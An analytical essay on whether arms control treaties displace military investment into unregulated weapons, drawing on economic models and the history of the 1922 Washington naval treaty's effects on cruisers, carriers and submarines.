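# Do arms control treaties push military investment into unregulated technologies?

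## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An arms control treaty is an agreement between states that limits or bans the making, holding, testing or use of some weapons. No treaty covers everything a military can buy, and there is an old worry that the money, engineers and military purposes behind a limited weapon will move to one the treaty doesn't limit. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, raised this worry in a 1973 essay, which the historian Ernest May summarises in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's 1994 collection, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. According to May, Bull argued that the great powers' agreement to limit big-gun warships between the world wars stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. He warned the negotiators of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over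 nuclear missiles from 1969, that limiting only intercontinental missiles might have a similar effect.

Bull favoured limited arms control agreements but was sceptical of general disarmament. He reached this view after going through the records of the 1930s disarmament conferences, one of his first research jobs, as Robert O'Neill recounts in Bell and Thatcher (2008), *Remembering Hedley*. He set out the logic of his warning before SALT opened, in a conference paper in the Institute for Strategic Studies' *The Super-Powers* (1969). The usual argument for a comprehensive treaty was that a partial one would redirect military competition to whatever it left uncovered. Bull thought a comprehensive treaty unworkable because negotiators always have to leave something out. A treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, for example, omits warhead stockpiles and some other means of delivering them.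 New technology outside a treaty's terms could also nullify it. So when judging whether an agreement was worth having, he considered, among other things, how it would redirect the arms race.

Costlow (2022) makes a stronger claim than Bull in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, saying that agreements typically do not end competition between states but "merely shift that competition into other uncontrolled areas". Taken literally, "merely" implies that all of the competition continues in those other areas, whereas Bull's version requires only that some investment move.

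### Terms

A treaty's controlled class is the weapons or activities it limits, and its uncontrolled class is those it leaves free. The same kind of weapon can fall in both classes. David Koplow points out that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty restricted where states could put weapons, not whether they could own them. A nuclear warhead can therefore be in the controlled class in orbit and in the uncontrolled class in a silo. Limits can be quantitative, capping how many weapons a state holds, or qualitative, capping characteristics of each weapon such as a warship's size or a missile's range.

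Displacement is investment in an uncontrolled class beyond what there would have been without the treaty. Most of the difficulty is in estimating that counterfactual, because budgets record only what states actually spent. Suppose a state spends 100 a year on missiles and 20 on drones. It signs a treaty on missiles, and five years later it spends 60 on missiles and 50 on drones. Drone spending has risen by 30. If it would have stayed at 20 without the treaty, displacement is the full 30, but if it would have risen to 45 anyway, displacement is only 5. The fall in missile spending needs the same treatment, since the state might have cut missiles without the treaty.

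Displacement can even be negative, meaning that a cap on one weapon reduces spending on another. A cap raises demand for substitutes, which can do the capped weapon's job, but it can lower demand for complements, which are worth more when a state also has the capped weapon. For example, destroyers that screen battleships are less useful to a navy with fewer battleships, so a cap on battleships could also reduce spending on destroyers.

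The classes are harder to separate in military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would leave decision-support systems uncontrolled, although both might use much the same software to recognise targets. A treaty could instead limit training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Every model trained with less compute than the limit would then belong to the uncontrolled class.

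### Five routes from a treaty to new weapons

The simplest way a treaty could shift military investment is by freeing money. If a state stops building battleships, its navy may keep the money saved. The treasury may instead take it back, which is what David Lloyd George's government in Britain wanted from a naval agreement after the First World War. Because the money can go to any other weapon or to none, this mechanism does not predict any particular substitute.

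A treaty also restricts a weapon without removing the military need it served. Japan and France both came out of the 1922 Washington naval treaty with smaller battle fleets than the leading powers, and John H. Maurer, in the last chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, writes that both tried to compensate with cruisers and submarines. He finds considerable merit in the view that the treaty redirected naval competition. The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz, who holds that view, compares treaties to price controls, which hold prices down for a while but leave the causes of inflation in place. If the remaining military need drives investment, money should go to close substitutes for the restricted weapon, even when the treaty saves no money.

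A treaty's wording also matters, because a limit has to define what it covers, and weapons designers can see from the definition what remains unrestricted. The SALT agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. MIRV technology puts several warheads on one missile, each sent to its own target, so a state could add warheads without adding launchers. Treaty drafters sometimes respond with a general-purpose criterion, which bans anything intended for a forbidden purpose instead of listing forbidden items. This leaves designers far fewer ways around the treaty, but inspectors then have to establish intent.

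A government may also have to strike a ratification bargain at home, promising new weapons to its military or legislature in return for their support for the treaty. These weapons need not replace anything, since generals or senators may have wanted them for years and can use the treaty as leverage. Bull's paper for the Institute for Strategic Studies lists placating the military among the ordinary domestic reasons for arms decisions, along with sustaining some part of the arms industry and finding funds for another project.

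Efforts to sustain the industry can shift investment even without a bargain. When a government cancels a programme, laboratories and shipyards are left with skilled people who have nothing to build, so their managers and political allies seek new contracts. How often they succeed is an open question. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy in 1921, feared that a halt in battleship building would instead leave yards idle until they lost the capacity to build large warships at all. Skills that no other customer needs are more likely to decay than to move to new work.

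### Rival explanations

Spending on an uncontrolled weapon can rise after a treaty for reasons that have little to do with the treaty, perhaps because the technology was coming anyway. Bull's 1969 paper already describes MIRVs as successfully tested, three years before the agreement that left them unrestricted. A treaty can still speed up the development of a weapon that it did not originate, but only that acceleration counts as displacement.

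States may instead agree to limit only the weapons they no longer want. Berkowitz argues that domestic politics would have ruled out heavy battleship spending in the 1920s even without the Washington treaty, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. He also holds that it spurred the development of new weapons. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a treaty that stopped nobody from building battleships would not have freed money for other weapons or deprived navies of ships they would have built, though its wording might still have steered designers. Maurer disagrees that the treaty was irrelevant. British attempts to reach a naval agreement with the United States had failed in 1919, and just before the conference the British government was resigned to building at least eight new battleships and battle cruisers. The powers then kept many of their old ships and gave up most of the new ones,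 but states discarding what they no longer valued would be expected to do the reverse. Maurer's argument seems stronger, though he grants that by the summer of 1921 the British, American and Japanese governments all wanted relief from the cost.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that rivalry drives both the treaty and the new weapons. Two states that fear each other will arm and may also negotiate, without either activity causing the other. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks describes American policy in the Cold War as a single strategy that combined arms racing with arms control and used treaties to limit areas of Soviet strength. If that is right, some of the new American weapons were part of the plan from the start.

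In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that adversaries of the United States arm in pursuit of their own political goals, with minimal regard for what Washington does, and ignore treaties when they become inconvenient. This is hard to reconcile with Costlow's claim, although the National Institute for Public Policy published both and both are arguments against arms control. A state that ignores a limit has no need to shift investment to weapons the treaty doesn't cover, so cheating and displacement can't both be the main response for the same weapons in the same state.

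The foreword to Dodge's study quotes the strategist Colin Gray's quip, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If Gray was right, states tend to sign treaties when military spending is about to fall anyway, so simply comparing budgets before and after a treaty will understate how much investment it pushed into unregulated technologies. The same comparison will overstate the shift when rivals sign during an arms race.

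### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a state was funding a weapon before anyone proposed the treaty, the treaty can at most have sped it up. A later start is much weaker evidence either way. Dodge points to the steep growth in the number and lethality of Soviet warheads after 1972. That timing fits the view that Moscow's goals drove the build-up regardless of any agreement, but it fits displacement equally well, because the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads. Governments also act before a treaty is signed. Japan, for example, hurried to finish the battleship *Mutsu* before the Washington Conference could stop it. A programme that starts shortly before signature may therefore be a response to the expected treaty.

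Decision-makers' own documents can show whether the treaty figured in the decision. A cabinet minute that approves cruisers because the treaty forbids battleships is about the most direct evidence of displacement available, and a budget request that never mentions the treaty is some evidence against it. But officials also write to persuade. Bull observed that armed services and industrial groups often need to produce strategic doctrines that serve their purposes, and a treaty gives them a convenient reason to ask for something they already wanted. What they wrote before the negotiations is therefore stronger evidence. The available records are also uneven across countries. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay on the aims of arms limitation, notes that historians have few documents from key actors such as the Soviet Union. Even when documents show that the treaty mattered to a decision,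 they may not show how much.

Comparing members with states outside the treaty comes closer to showing what would have happened without it. If outsiders took up the uncontrolled weapon at the same time and on a similar scale, the technology was probably coming anyway. If only members did, displacement becomes more plausible. The comparison is weakened by the fact that states don't join treaties at random. The reference article *Arms Control and Arms Race* distinguishes rivalry-specific agreements, which adversaries tailor to their own strategic relationship, from general ones intended for all states, and gives the 1922 naval treaty as an example of the rivalry-specific kind. States outside a rivalry-specific treaty mostly have weaker motives to arm, or much less money. A general treaty may leave few outsiders to compare, and some of those stayed out precisely because they wanted the weapon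 it restricts. Outsiders also watch and copy members, so a shift caused by the treaty can appear in both groups and cancel out in the comparison.

The remaining test is whether states return to a weapon once the limit on it ends. If the treaty was holding back a weapon they still wanted, they should return to it and perhaps abandon the substitute. If they don't, they may never have wanted the weapon. Equally, the substitute may have improved so much in the meantime that the old weapon is no longer worth buying, in which case the treaty still affects investment after it has ended. The test is also flawed because limits rarely end in calm periods. Naval arms control broke down in the 1930s as Japan expanded in China and relations among the powers worsened, and states in that position buy more of most weapons, whether or not a treaty had limited them.

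Each of these tests is weak alone, but their weaknesses differ. Misleading archives do not change when programmes began, and a bad choice of comparison states does not change what a cabinet wrote down. A case is therefore much stronger when three or four tests agree than when it rests on dates alone. Even then, the tests are better at showing that displacement happened than at measuring how much.

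### When displacement does harm

Shifting military investment into unregulated technologies does not necessarily make the outcome worse. Maurer judges that the cruiser competition of the 1920s was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race that the Washington treaty prevented. His judgement also relies on a counterfactual, because three navies never finished the ships they had planned, but the plans were detailed and some of the hulls were already under construction. In other cases the substitute could be worse because it is harder for inspectors to count, quicker to fire in a crisis, or easier for other states to copy.

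Whether displacement counts as a loss also depends on what the treaty was for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims. People who seek disarmament want to reduce the overall level of weapons and dismantle the organisations that produce them. For them almost any displacement is a loss, because the same firms and services carry on with a new product. People who seek stability want neither side to gain by striking first. They can welcome a shift from large land-based missiles, which an enemy can target and destroy, to submarine missiles, which are much harder to find. Some governments instead seek advantage, and they consider a treaty successful if it moves the competition into a field where they lead, though the rival who has to follow them there will disagree.

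## What formal models predict

An economist can calculate displacement by solving a model with and without a treaty and subtracting one result from the other. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and the best-known model of an arms race can't show displacement at all. In the equations of Lewis Richardson, a British mathematician, each of two rivals arms faster when the other has more weapons and more slowly when its own stock has become a burden. In *Economics of the Arms Race*, a 1983 survey, the economist Green points out that these equations treat all of a nation's weapons as alike. A treaty could slow the race in such a model, but it couldn't move spending from one kind of weapon to another, because the model has only one kind.

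### Two weapons and a cap on one

Suppose a state can buy two weapons, a and b, at a cost of 1 per unit, and its security S depends on how much it has of each:

S = (√a + √b)²

The square roots give each weapon diminishing returns, so a mixture works better than the same total of either one alone. A hundred units of one weapon give S = 100, while 50 units of each give S = 200. Enough b can make up for missing a, so the weapons are substitutes, though imperfect ones.

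The state starts with 50 units each of a and b. A treaty then caps a at 20. To keep S at 200, the state has to raise b to about 93.5, since (√200 − √20)² ≈ 93.5. Its total spending rises from 100 to about 113.5. The state needs 43.5 more units of b to replace 30 units of a because each additional unit of b makes up for less of the lost a. If b could replace a one for one, 30 more units would have been enough. Critics of arms control worry about this result, that the state spends more and is no safer.

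But the state presumably wanted S = 200 because of a rival, and the treaty binds the rival too. If the rival's matching cut lowers the security the state needs to 100, b falls to about 30.6. Without the cap, the state would have met that lower need by buying 25 units of each. The cap therefore raises b by 5.6 units, but the smaller threat lowers it by 25, so b ends up 19.4 units below where it started. If the treaty caused the rival's cut, displacement is negative. If the rival was going to cut anyway, perhaps because it had run out of money, b would have been 25 without the treaty, and displacement is 5.6. The state buys the same amounts in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from its budget.

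If the capped state needs an S of about 133, it buys exactly 50 of b, as it did before the cap. In this example, then, a treaty displaces investment only if it reduces the security a state needs by less than a third. Total spending is unchanged at S = 180. Between these two values, the treaty displaces investment into b but still reduces total spending. At S = 150, for example, b rises to 60.5 and total spending falls to 80.5.

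The same equation applies when the treaty only frees money. If the military keeps its budget of 100, it can spend the 30 it saved on b, which brings b to 80 and S to 180. If the treasury takes the 30 back, b stays at 50 and S drops to 133.

The cases so far assume that the state either aims at a fixed level of security or spends a fixed sum. Real governments do some of both, and they also accept a little less security when it becomes expensive. One way to model this is to assume that every doubling of security is worth the same to the government, which keeps buying until the next unit isn't worth its price. In symbols, it maximises 100 × ln S − a − b, where the factor of 100 is set so that it buys 50 of each when there is no treaty. Under the cap it buys about 64.2 of b and lets S fall to 156. Displacement is 14.2, a third of what it was when the government insisted on S = 200, even though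 the rival has done nothing to help.

| Case | a | b | Total spending | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cap, security held at 200 | 20 | 93.5 | 113.5 | 200 |
| Cap, military keeps its whole budget | 20 | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Cap, government weighs security against cost | 20 | 64.2 | 84.2 | 156 |
| Cap, treasury takes the saving | 20 | 50 | 70 | 133 |
| Cap, security needed falls to 100 | 20 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 100 |
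| No cap, security needed is 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Complements behave differently. Submarines and the missiles they carry are an example, since neither is much use without the other. A simple equation for such a pair is:

S = 1/(1/a + 1/b)

Fifty units of each weapon now give S = 25. Once the treaty caps a at 20, S stays below 20 however much b the government buys, so a government determined to keep S at 25 can't do so. S is 14.3 with 50 units of b and 19.6 with 1,000. The government that weighs security against cost cuts b from 50 to about 35.8, so displacement is −14.2. The same cap and the same government therefore produce opposite results depending on whether b replaces a or supports it, as the destroyers that screen battleships do. The supporting case is easy to overlook because people who worry about displacement tend to think of weapons that could replace the restricted one.

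These figures depend on equations chosen for convenience, and nobody has measured how well drones, for example, substitute for missiles. The assumption that every unit costs 1 is also doubtful. Green notes that developing a weapon has high fixed costs, so its average cost falls over a long stretch of production. If a state turned to b, b would get cheaper as the state bought more, which would strengthen the shift. The few units of a that the treaty still allowed would become expensive. The state might give them up altogether, or spread the cost by selling the weapon abroad, which Green describes as an ordinary way to hold down the price of arms at home.

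### How widely to draw the limit

The obvious remedy is to cap b as well. If the treaty holds both weapons in the first example to 20, S can't rise above 80. In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Ferguson (1961) gave a simple analysis of how disarmament measures affect the economics of military power, and concluded that a measure has a greater effect the more broadly it defines the weapons it limits.

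His results on narrow measures are less obvious. Under the restricted conditions he assumed, narrow limits can reinforce one another, and banning an inefficient weapon that nobody uses may still have an effect. In an invented example, three weapons can each do a certain job, at costs of 100, 120 and 200. Banning only the first raises the cost of the job by 20. Banning only the second changes nothing, because a sensible state would buy the first anyway. Banning both raises the cost by 100, although the separate effects add up to only 20. The ban on the second weapon matters once the first is banned, because the state would otherwise switch to it.

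Ferguson also thought that several narrow limits might make it disproportionately hard to build a secret, illegal capability. That seems plausible if a hidden force needs several things at once, such as warheads, delivery systems and a test site, because a cheating state would have to conceal all of them.

A narrow treaty therefore looks better as part of a series than alone. Ferguson adds that if one agreement makes the next easier to reach, the expected effect of a narrow first measure is larger. This matters in practice because a broad treaty is usually harder to agree on. But the first treaty could also make the second harder to reach. By the time negotiators turn to b, the state may have built a lot of it, giving officers, manufacturers and members of parliament a reason to keep it. Displacement under the first treaty would then have created opposition to the second, an effect that a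 calculation of weapon costs leaves out.

### From numbers to quality

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), uses no equations, but its argument works like a model, with two kinds of race and a rule for moving between them. States can compete in numbers, by adding more of the weapons they have, or in quality, by replacing them with better ones. Huntington wrote that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone. They take certain areas out of the competition and "thereby direct that competition into other channels". In his argument, a limit on numbers pushes states towards quality, and a limit on innovation pushes them back towards numbers.

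Huntington approved of the first of these shifts. He argued that in a race for numbers, the side with more resources and determination eventually pulls ahead for good, and the other may decide to fight before that happens. He compared a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because every new weapon puts both sides back at the starting line, so they tend to stay roughly equal. A race for numbers also burdens the public more, because it takes more and more people and resources out of civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. New weapons mostly replace old ones within the military budget. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while iron-armoured ships were replacing wooden ones. It also fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, when Britain introduced the *Dreadnought*, a battleship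 that made all earlier ones obsolete.

If that is the usual pattern, shifting investment into quality needn't cost much. Huntington allowed one exception, when a state tries to keep both its old and new forces. A cap above zero might encourage this, since each side may be reluctant to give up its permitted quantity of the old weapon.

In 1958 both superpowers were trying to build intercontinental missiles, then a new technology. He thought a ban on building and testing them might be disastrous if it set off a race to produce more aircraft and bases.

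Green reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. Economists find that a few firms selling identical goods tend to settle on a stable price, and that innovation upsets this. By analogy, he expects new weapons to destabilise a military rivalry, because they suddenly change the pace of building and leave each side less sure what the other can do. He finds it ironic that the SALT agreement may have reduced long-term security by capping numbers. There is little historical evidence to settle the disagreement. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors classified the thirteen arms races on his list, and at most one of the twelve that had ended was a race in quality alone. Huntington's argument also depends on both sides making the same discoveries at about the same time. Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, objected in a commentary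 that the weaker side might pull ahead in some round and not wait for the other to catch up.

Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the American government's arms control agency, argue that limits on quality can't be fully separated from limits on numbers. A cap on battleships has to define a battleship by some of its characteristics, and a ban on a new kind of weapon is a numerical limit of zero. Most real treaties therefore limit both quality and numbers, so Huntington's rule gives a clear prediction only for the extreme cases.

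Gessert and Cover distinguish three kinds of improvement, which helps in judging how much a shift towards quality matters: those that threaten to give one side a decisive advantage, those that force the other side to reorganise its forces, and those that just make a weapon work better. A treaty that diverted research into slightly more reliable tank engines would have displaced investment to little effect. They also list the reasons people usually gave for the growing competition in quality: states could afford only so many soldiers and weapons, technology seemed to offer almost endless improvements, and better weapons are an obvious advantage in war. None of those reasons involves a treaty, so at least some of the shift from numbers to quality would have happened without one.

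How strongly a state responds may also depend on whether it is ahead. Huntington observed that innovation tends to favour the side with fewer weapons, at least for a while. In 1852 France had 45 sailing ships of the line and Britain had 73. France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. France then moved first to iron armour, and in May 1861 it had fifteen ironclads built or under construction to Britain's seven. Britain was ahead again by 1866, with nineteen to thirteen. If a treaty fixed unequal numbers, innovation would be the weaker side's only legal way to catch up, giving it more reason to spend on research. The leader also has a motive to innovate. Huntington defended Britain's decision to build the *Dreadnought* first, even though it devalued dozens of British ships, because other navies were about to build something similar.

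The political scientist Vally Koubi addressed this question with a formal model in 1999. In her model, a state's research spending changes with its position in the technology race. If this is right, the same cap could displace different amounts of investment in the two countries that sign it, so an estimate for one might not apply to the other.

### When bureaus do the choosing

The models above treat the state as one decision-maker. In 1981 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator instead modelled treaties like SALT with defence bureaus making the decisions. Each bureau can either buy more of the existing weapons or fund research on new ones. Two theorems give the conditions under which a treaty leads to innovation in weapons and to higher military spending. Brito and Intriligator concluded that such treaties would generally speed up the race to develop better weapons, could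 bring in new weapons that make war more likely, and might leave both countries spending more and less secure.

A missile command that can't buy missiles has a reason to spend the money on research rather than give it back. If the bureau only kept its existing budget, the result would be the third line of the table above, where b rises to 80 and total spending stays at 100. For total spending to rise, someone has to persuade the people who approve the budget. A new weapon on the other side would help, and the other side's bureaus have the same reasons to develop one.

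A theorem of this kind shows that a treaty can backfire when certain conditions hold. How often they hold depends on who controls the budget. If a finance ministry cut the bureau's allowance along with its missiles, the bureau would have no spare money for research.

Green cites this work and finds the conclusion unsurprising, given how bureaucratic both military establishments were. He expects effort to shift towards weapons and qualities that an agreement doesn't cover, such as cruise missiles or greater accuracy. He reaches the same conclusion by analogy with cartels. When an agreement or a regulator stops firms from competing on price, they often compete in some other way. His classic example is the American airline industry before deregulation in 1978, where airlines that couldn't undercut each other's fares offered better service instead. He infers that limiting only some dimensions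 of a rivalry can make the parties worse off.

The airline analogy is better evidence that limits shift investment into unregulated areas than that the shift does harm. Passengers benefited from the better service, and the airlines' own shareholders and customers bore the cost. Whether new missiles leave two countries worse off depends on how they affect the risk of war, which has no parallel in the airline case. Green also describes SALT as having reduced military spending somewhat, which doesn't fit the prediction that spending would rise.

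Green thinks models with one decision-maker and models with many can complement each other. The first kind suits high-level strategic choices, and the second explains the day-to-day decisions that keep an arms race going. Using both seems sensible for displacement too. A head of government may sign a treaty for reasons that fit the single decision-maker model quite well, but hundreds of officials who had no part in signing it then decide how to spend their budgets.

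*Arms races and proliferation*, a later work by Brito and Intriligator, deals directly or indirectly with the problems that arise when one party to a decision has better information than another. One of these is the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and wants something slightly different. A cabinet, for example, relies on its weapons laboratories. If a laboratory's director says after a treaty that the country needs a new warhead as a precaution, the cabinet may have no good way to tell whether it does or whether the laboratory just wants the work. Some displacement could therefore happen that the government would have refused if it had known as much as the director.

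### Unknown weapons and uncertain rivals

The worked example also assumes that b exists and that its effectiveness is known. Suppose b is still in development and might turn out half as effective per unit as its designers hope. A state that wanted to be sure of S = 200 under the cap would have to plan for about 187 units, rather than the 93.5 it would need if b worked as hoped. A less cautious government might wait for the test results and buy nothing yet. Uncertainty can therefore increase or reduce displacement, depending on how cautious the government is.

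Unknown technology also gives states a reason to research weapons they don't plan to build. In *Technical Innovation and Arms Control*, Gelber describes both superpowers in SALT as under pressure to develop better weapons and needing to guard against the other designing its way around the limits. Research is a kind of insurance against that. It would appear as displacement in the research budget but might never appear in the number of weapons deployed, so a study that counted only one could easily get the wrong answer. Unknown technology weakens Ferguson's remedy as well, since no definition can list a weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

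The most important assumption is probably the one about the rival. The example assumed that the security the state needed fell from 200 to 100. If instead two identical states sign the treaty and each wants to be exactly as strong as the other, they could both hold S at 200 and spend 113.5 each, or both let S fall to 133 and spend 70 each. They are equally strong in either case, and the model doesn't determine which outcome they will reach, because that depends on what each expects the other to do with b.

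Green gives a reason to expect the expensive outcome. He scores each nation's security at 1.0 if neither increases its arms spending and at 0.8 if both do. If only one does, it gets 1.2 and the other gets 0.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each nation is better off increasing its spending whatever the other does, yet both are more secure if neither does than if both do. Green was writing about arms spending in general, but the same scores could apply to spending on a weapon that a treaty leaves uncontrolled.

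The result depends on the numbers. Green points out that if a joint build-up left both nations at 0.6, a nation whose rival was building would do better to hold back and get 0.7. He concludes that halting is then rational. That goes a little too far, because a nation that expects its rival to hold back can still get 1.2 by building. Still, the example implies that a weapon that would make both sides much less safe could attract less displaced investment than a milder one, at least once one side has it.

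A rival may also cheat on the cap itself. The threat then never shrinks, and the honest state ends up with the most expensive line of the table or something worse. Green expects even comprehensive agreements to break down eventually, as cartels do, unless someone can enforce them. Inspectors can catch some of this cheating, but they normally count only the weapons that a treaty limits, so each government has to rely on its own estimates of the other's spending on b. Huntington noted that armed services inevitably overstate an opponent's strength. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. Two governments that misjudged each other's purchases of b by as much could both end up spending 113.5, each convinced that it was only matching the other.

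## Historical evidence from warship limits and German disarmament

The naval treaty that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 worked much like the cap in the two-weapon example. It tightly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more thinly armoured battlecruisers. The signatories scrapped dozens of them, finished and unfinished, and agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start new ones for ten years. They also fixed total capital-ship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. Costlow puts the totals at about 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

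The rules for smaller ships were much looser. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the powers could build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines of up to 10,000 tons each. Their guns could not exceed 8 inches in calibre. The cap on total aircraft carrier tonnage was well above what any navy then had. Article XIX of the treaty also barred the three Pacific powers from adding to their fortifications and naval bases on many islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

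Congress cut the American navy's budget from $816 million for the fiscal year 1921 to $340 million for 1924, and kept it below $390 million a year for the rest of the decade. The budget would have stayed roughly level if the navy had kept the money it saved on battleships, so most of the saving went back to the treasury. The treaty cannot explain all of the cut, because the budget had already fallen to $540 million for the year beginning in July 1921, and the conference did not open until that November.

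Counts of new ships show where the remaining effort went. The minister in charge of the Royal Navy gave Parliament a count of ships laid down since the end of the First World War (Hansard, 1925). The table compares it with figures from the Congressional Record of early 1927 for ships begun since 1922.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, November 1918 to April 1925 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
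| Cruisers, 1922 to early 1927 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| Destroyers, November 1918 to April 1925 | 4 | 94 | 54 |
| Destroyers, 1922 to early 1927 | 2 | 0 | 35 |
| Submarines, November 1918 to April 1925 | 2 | 33 | 45 |
| Submarines, 1922 to early 1927 | 4 | 3 | 30 |

Although the periods overlap, the figures show fairly clearly that the United States almost stopped building the types of ship that the treaty did not limit. Britain turned to cruisers and built little else. Only Japan kept building all three types in large numbers, and other countries noticed. *Naval Power*, a 1924 newspaper article, counted 57 Japanese warships since the conference, compared with one minelayer for Britain and three submarines for the United States.

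The pace of Japanese building may hardly have changed, so what looks like displacement may not be. If Japan began 12 cruisers from 1922 onwards, at least 7 of the 19 in the Hansard count came earlier, and 7 in about three years is nearly the same rate as 12 in five. The Japanese government had authorised the programme in 1920 and largely suspended it during the conference. The programme therefore predates the treaty, though the treaty may have made the ships easier to afford.

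### Cruisers built to the limit

The treaty had a clearer effect on the size of cruisers than on their number. During the war Britain had already laid down the *Hawkins* class, ships of 9,800 tons with 7.5-inch guns, to hunt German raiders, and the American navy had decided before the conference to concentrate on large cruisers with 8-inch guns. The negotiators set the limit just above the *Hawkins* class. Every navy then built up to it, since a smaller cruiser would probably lose to one built to the limit.

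By the start of 1927 Britain had laid down or funded 12 cruisers, Japan 6, the United States 5, France 3 and Italy 2. Nearly all were 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, and each cost more than $10 million. That November the Royal Navy had 12 cruisers and one battleship under construction, according to Hansard (1927).

Historians who have worked in the naval archives mostly attribute this to the treaty. Costlow quotes two of them. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, writes that the navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. Stephen Roskill, who wrote the standard account of British naval policy in the period, concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of one class of ship. The British case is persuasive because the admirals built big cruisers reluctantly. They needed many small ones to protect trade routes, but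 foreign 8-inch cruisers outclassed the small ones they had.

In April 1923 the US Navy's General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on fleet design, asked for 12 cruisers at once as part of a plan to reach the 5:5:3 ratio in that class too. The treaty had set the ratio only for capital ships, but the Board cited the treaty to argue for ships outside the limit. Its requests are weak evidence that the treaty created the demand, because it had already asked for ten scout cruisers in 1915, as part of a huge programme, when no treaty was expected.

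Congress ignored the 1923 request and authorised eight cruisers in December 1924. By then Britain and Japan were pulling ahead, and a new American law excluding Japanese immigrants had caused a crisis with Tokyo. Rivalry influenced the vote at least as much as the treaty did.

The United States would have built some cruisers without the treaty, since 22 of its existing ones were obsolete. But American budgets from before the war suggest that battleships had been taking money from cruisers. In 1911 and 1912 supporters of President Taft's naval programme had to give up nearly all new cruisers and destroyers to keep one battleship a year. Once the treaty ruled out new battleships, a 10,000-ton cruiser was the most powerful ship an admiral could ask for. The treaty therefore most likely led navies to build bigger cruisers than they otherwise would have, and perhaps a few more of them.

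The three main powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain initially asked for 15 large cruisers and 55 smaller ones. The Americans wanted one limit on total tonnage, with each navy free to choose its own ships, and they later offered to accept 400,000 tons if 250,000 of it could be in 10,000-ton cruisers. This only loosely fits the prediction that weapons built under one treaty create opposition to the next, because the United States had barely started its large cruisers. It wanted them because it had few overseas bases and needed ships that could travel far without refuelling, whereas Britain had bases around the world.

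### Battlecruiser hulls become aircraft carriers

The treaty almost certainly caused four unfinished capital ships to become aircraft carriers. It forbade the powers to finish most of the capital ships they had under construction, but let each power convert two into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the normal limit of 27,000. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose two battlecruisers, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked one of them, so it converted the other, *Akagi*, and the battleship *Kaga*. Without the treaty, all four would have been completed as capital ships or, if the money had run out, scrapped.

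The treaty also limited carriers, so this shift in investment isn't strictly displacement. But the carrier cap was so loose that it didn't restrict construction for several years, and the treaty still steered money from the more tightly limited weapon towards the newer one.

The Royal Navy already had several carriers before the treaty, so it is harder to argue that the treaty gave navies the idea. *The Ingenuity of Imperial Japanese Aircraft Carriers* describes Japan's *Hōshō*, which entered service in 1922, as the first completed ship designed as a carrier from the keel up. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces the submarine, mine and torpedo to the nineteenth century and the aircraft to the first years of the twentieth. The treaty probably led the American and Japanese navies to acquire large carriers earlier than they otherwise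 would have.

The treaty can't by itself explain why Britain and the United States used carriers so differently, because it gave both the same carrier allowance. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* finds that the American and Japanese navies embraced carriers, while the Royal Navy lost its early lead because it was slow to adapt its doctrine and command structure. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) describes a smaller gap, concluding that all three navies underestimated air power, the British most and the Japanese least.

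In Britain the treaty may even have reduced spending on carriers. According to a study quoted by Costlow, the treaty made people expect further limits, so the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were hoping for large cuts.

### Japan's answer to its ratio

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage and got 60. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, who led the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy, declared that war with America had started that day. Roger Dingman, a historian of the conference writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that both countries' war plans assumed a decisive battle in the Pacific, and that Japanese strategists doubted 60 per cent would be enough to win it. Submarines, torpedoes and aircraft offered a way to sink part of the American fleet before that battle, or early in it.

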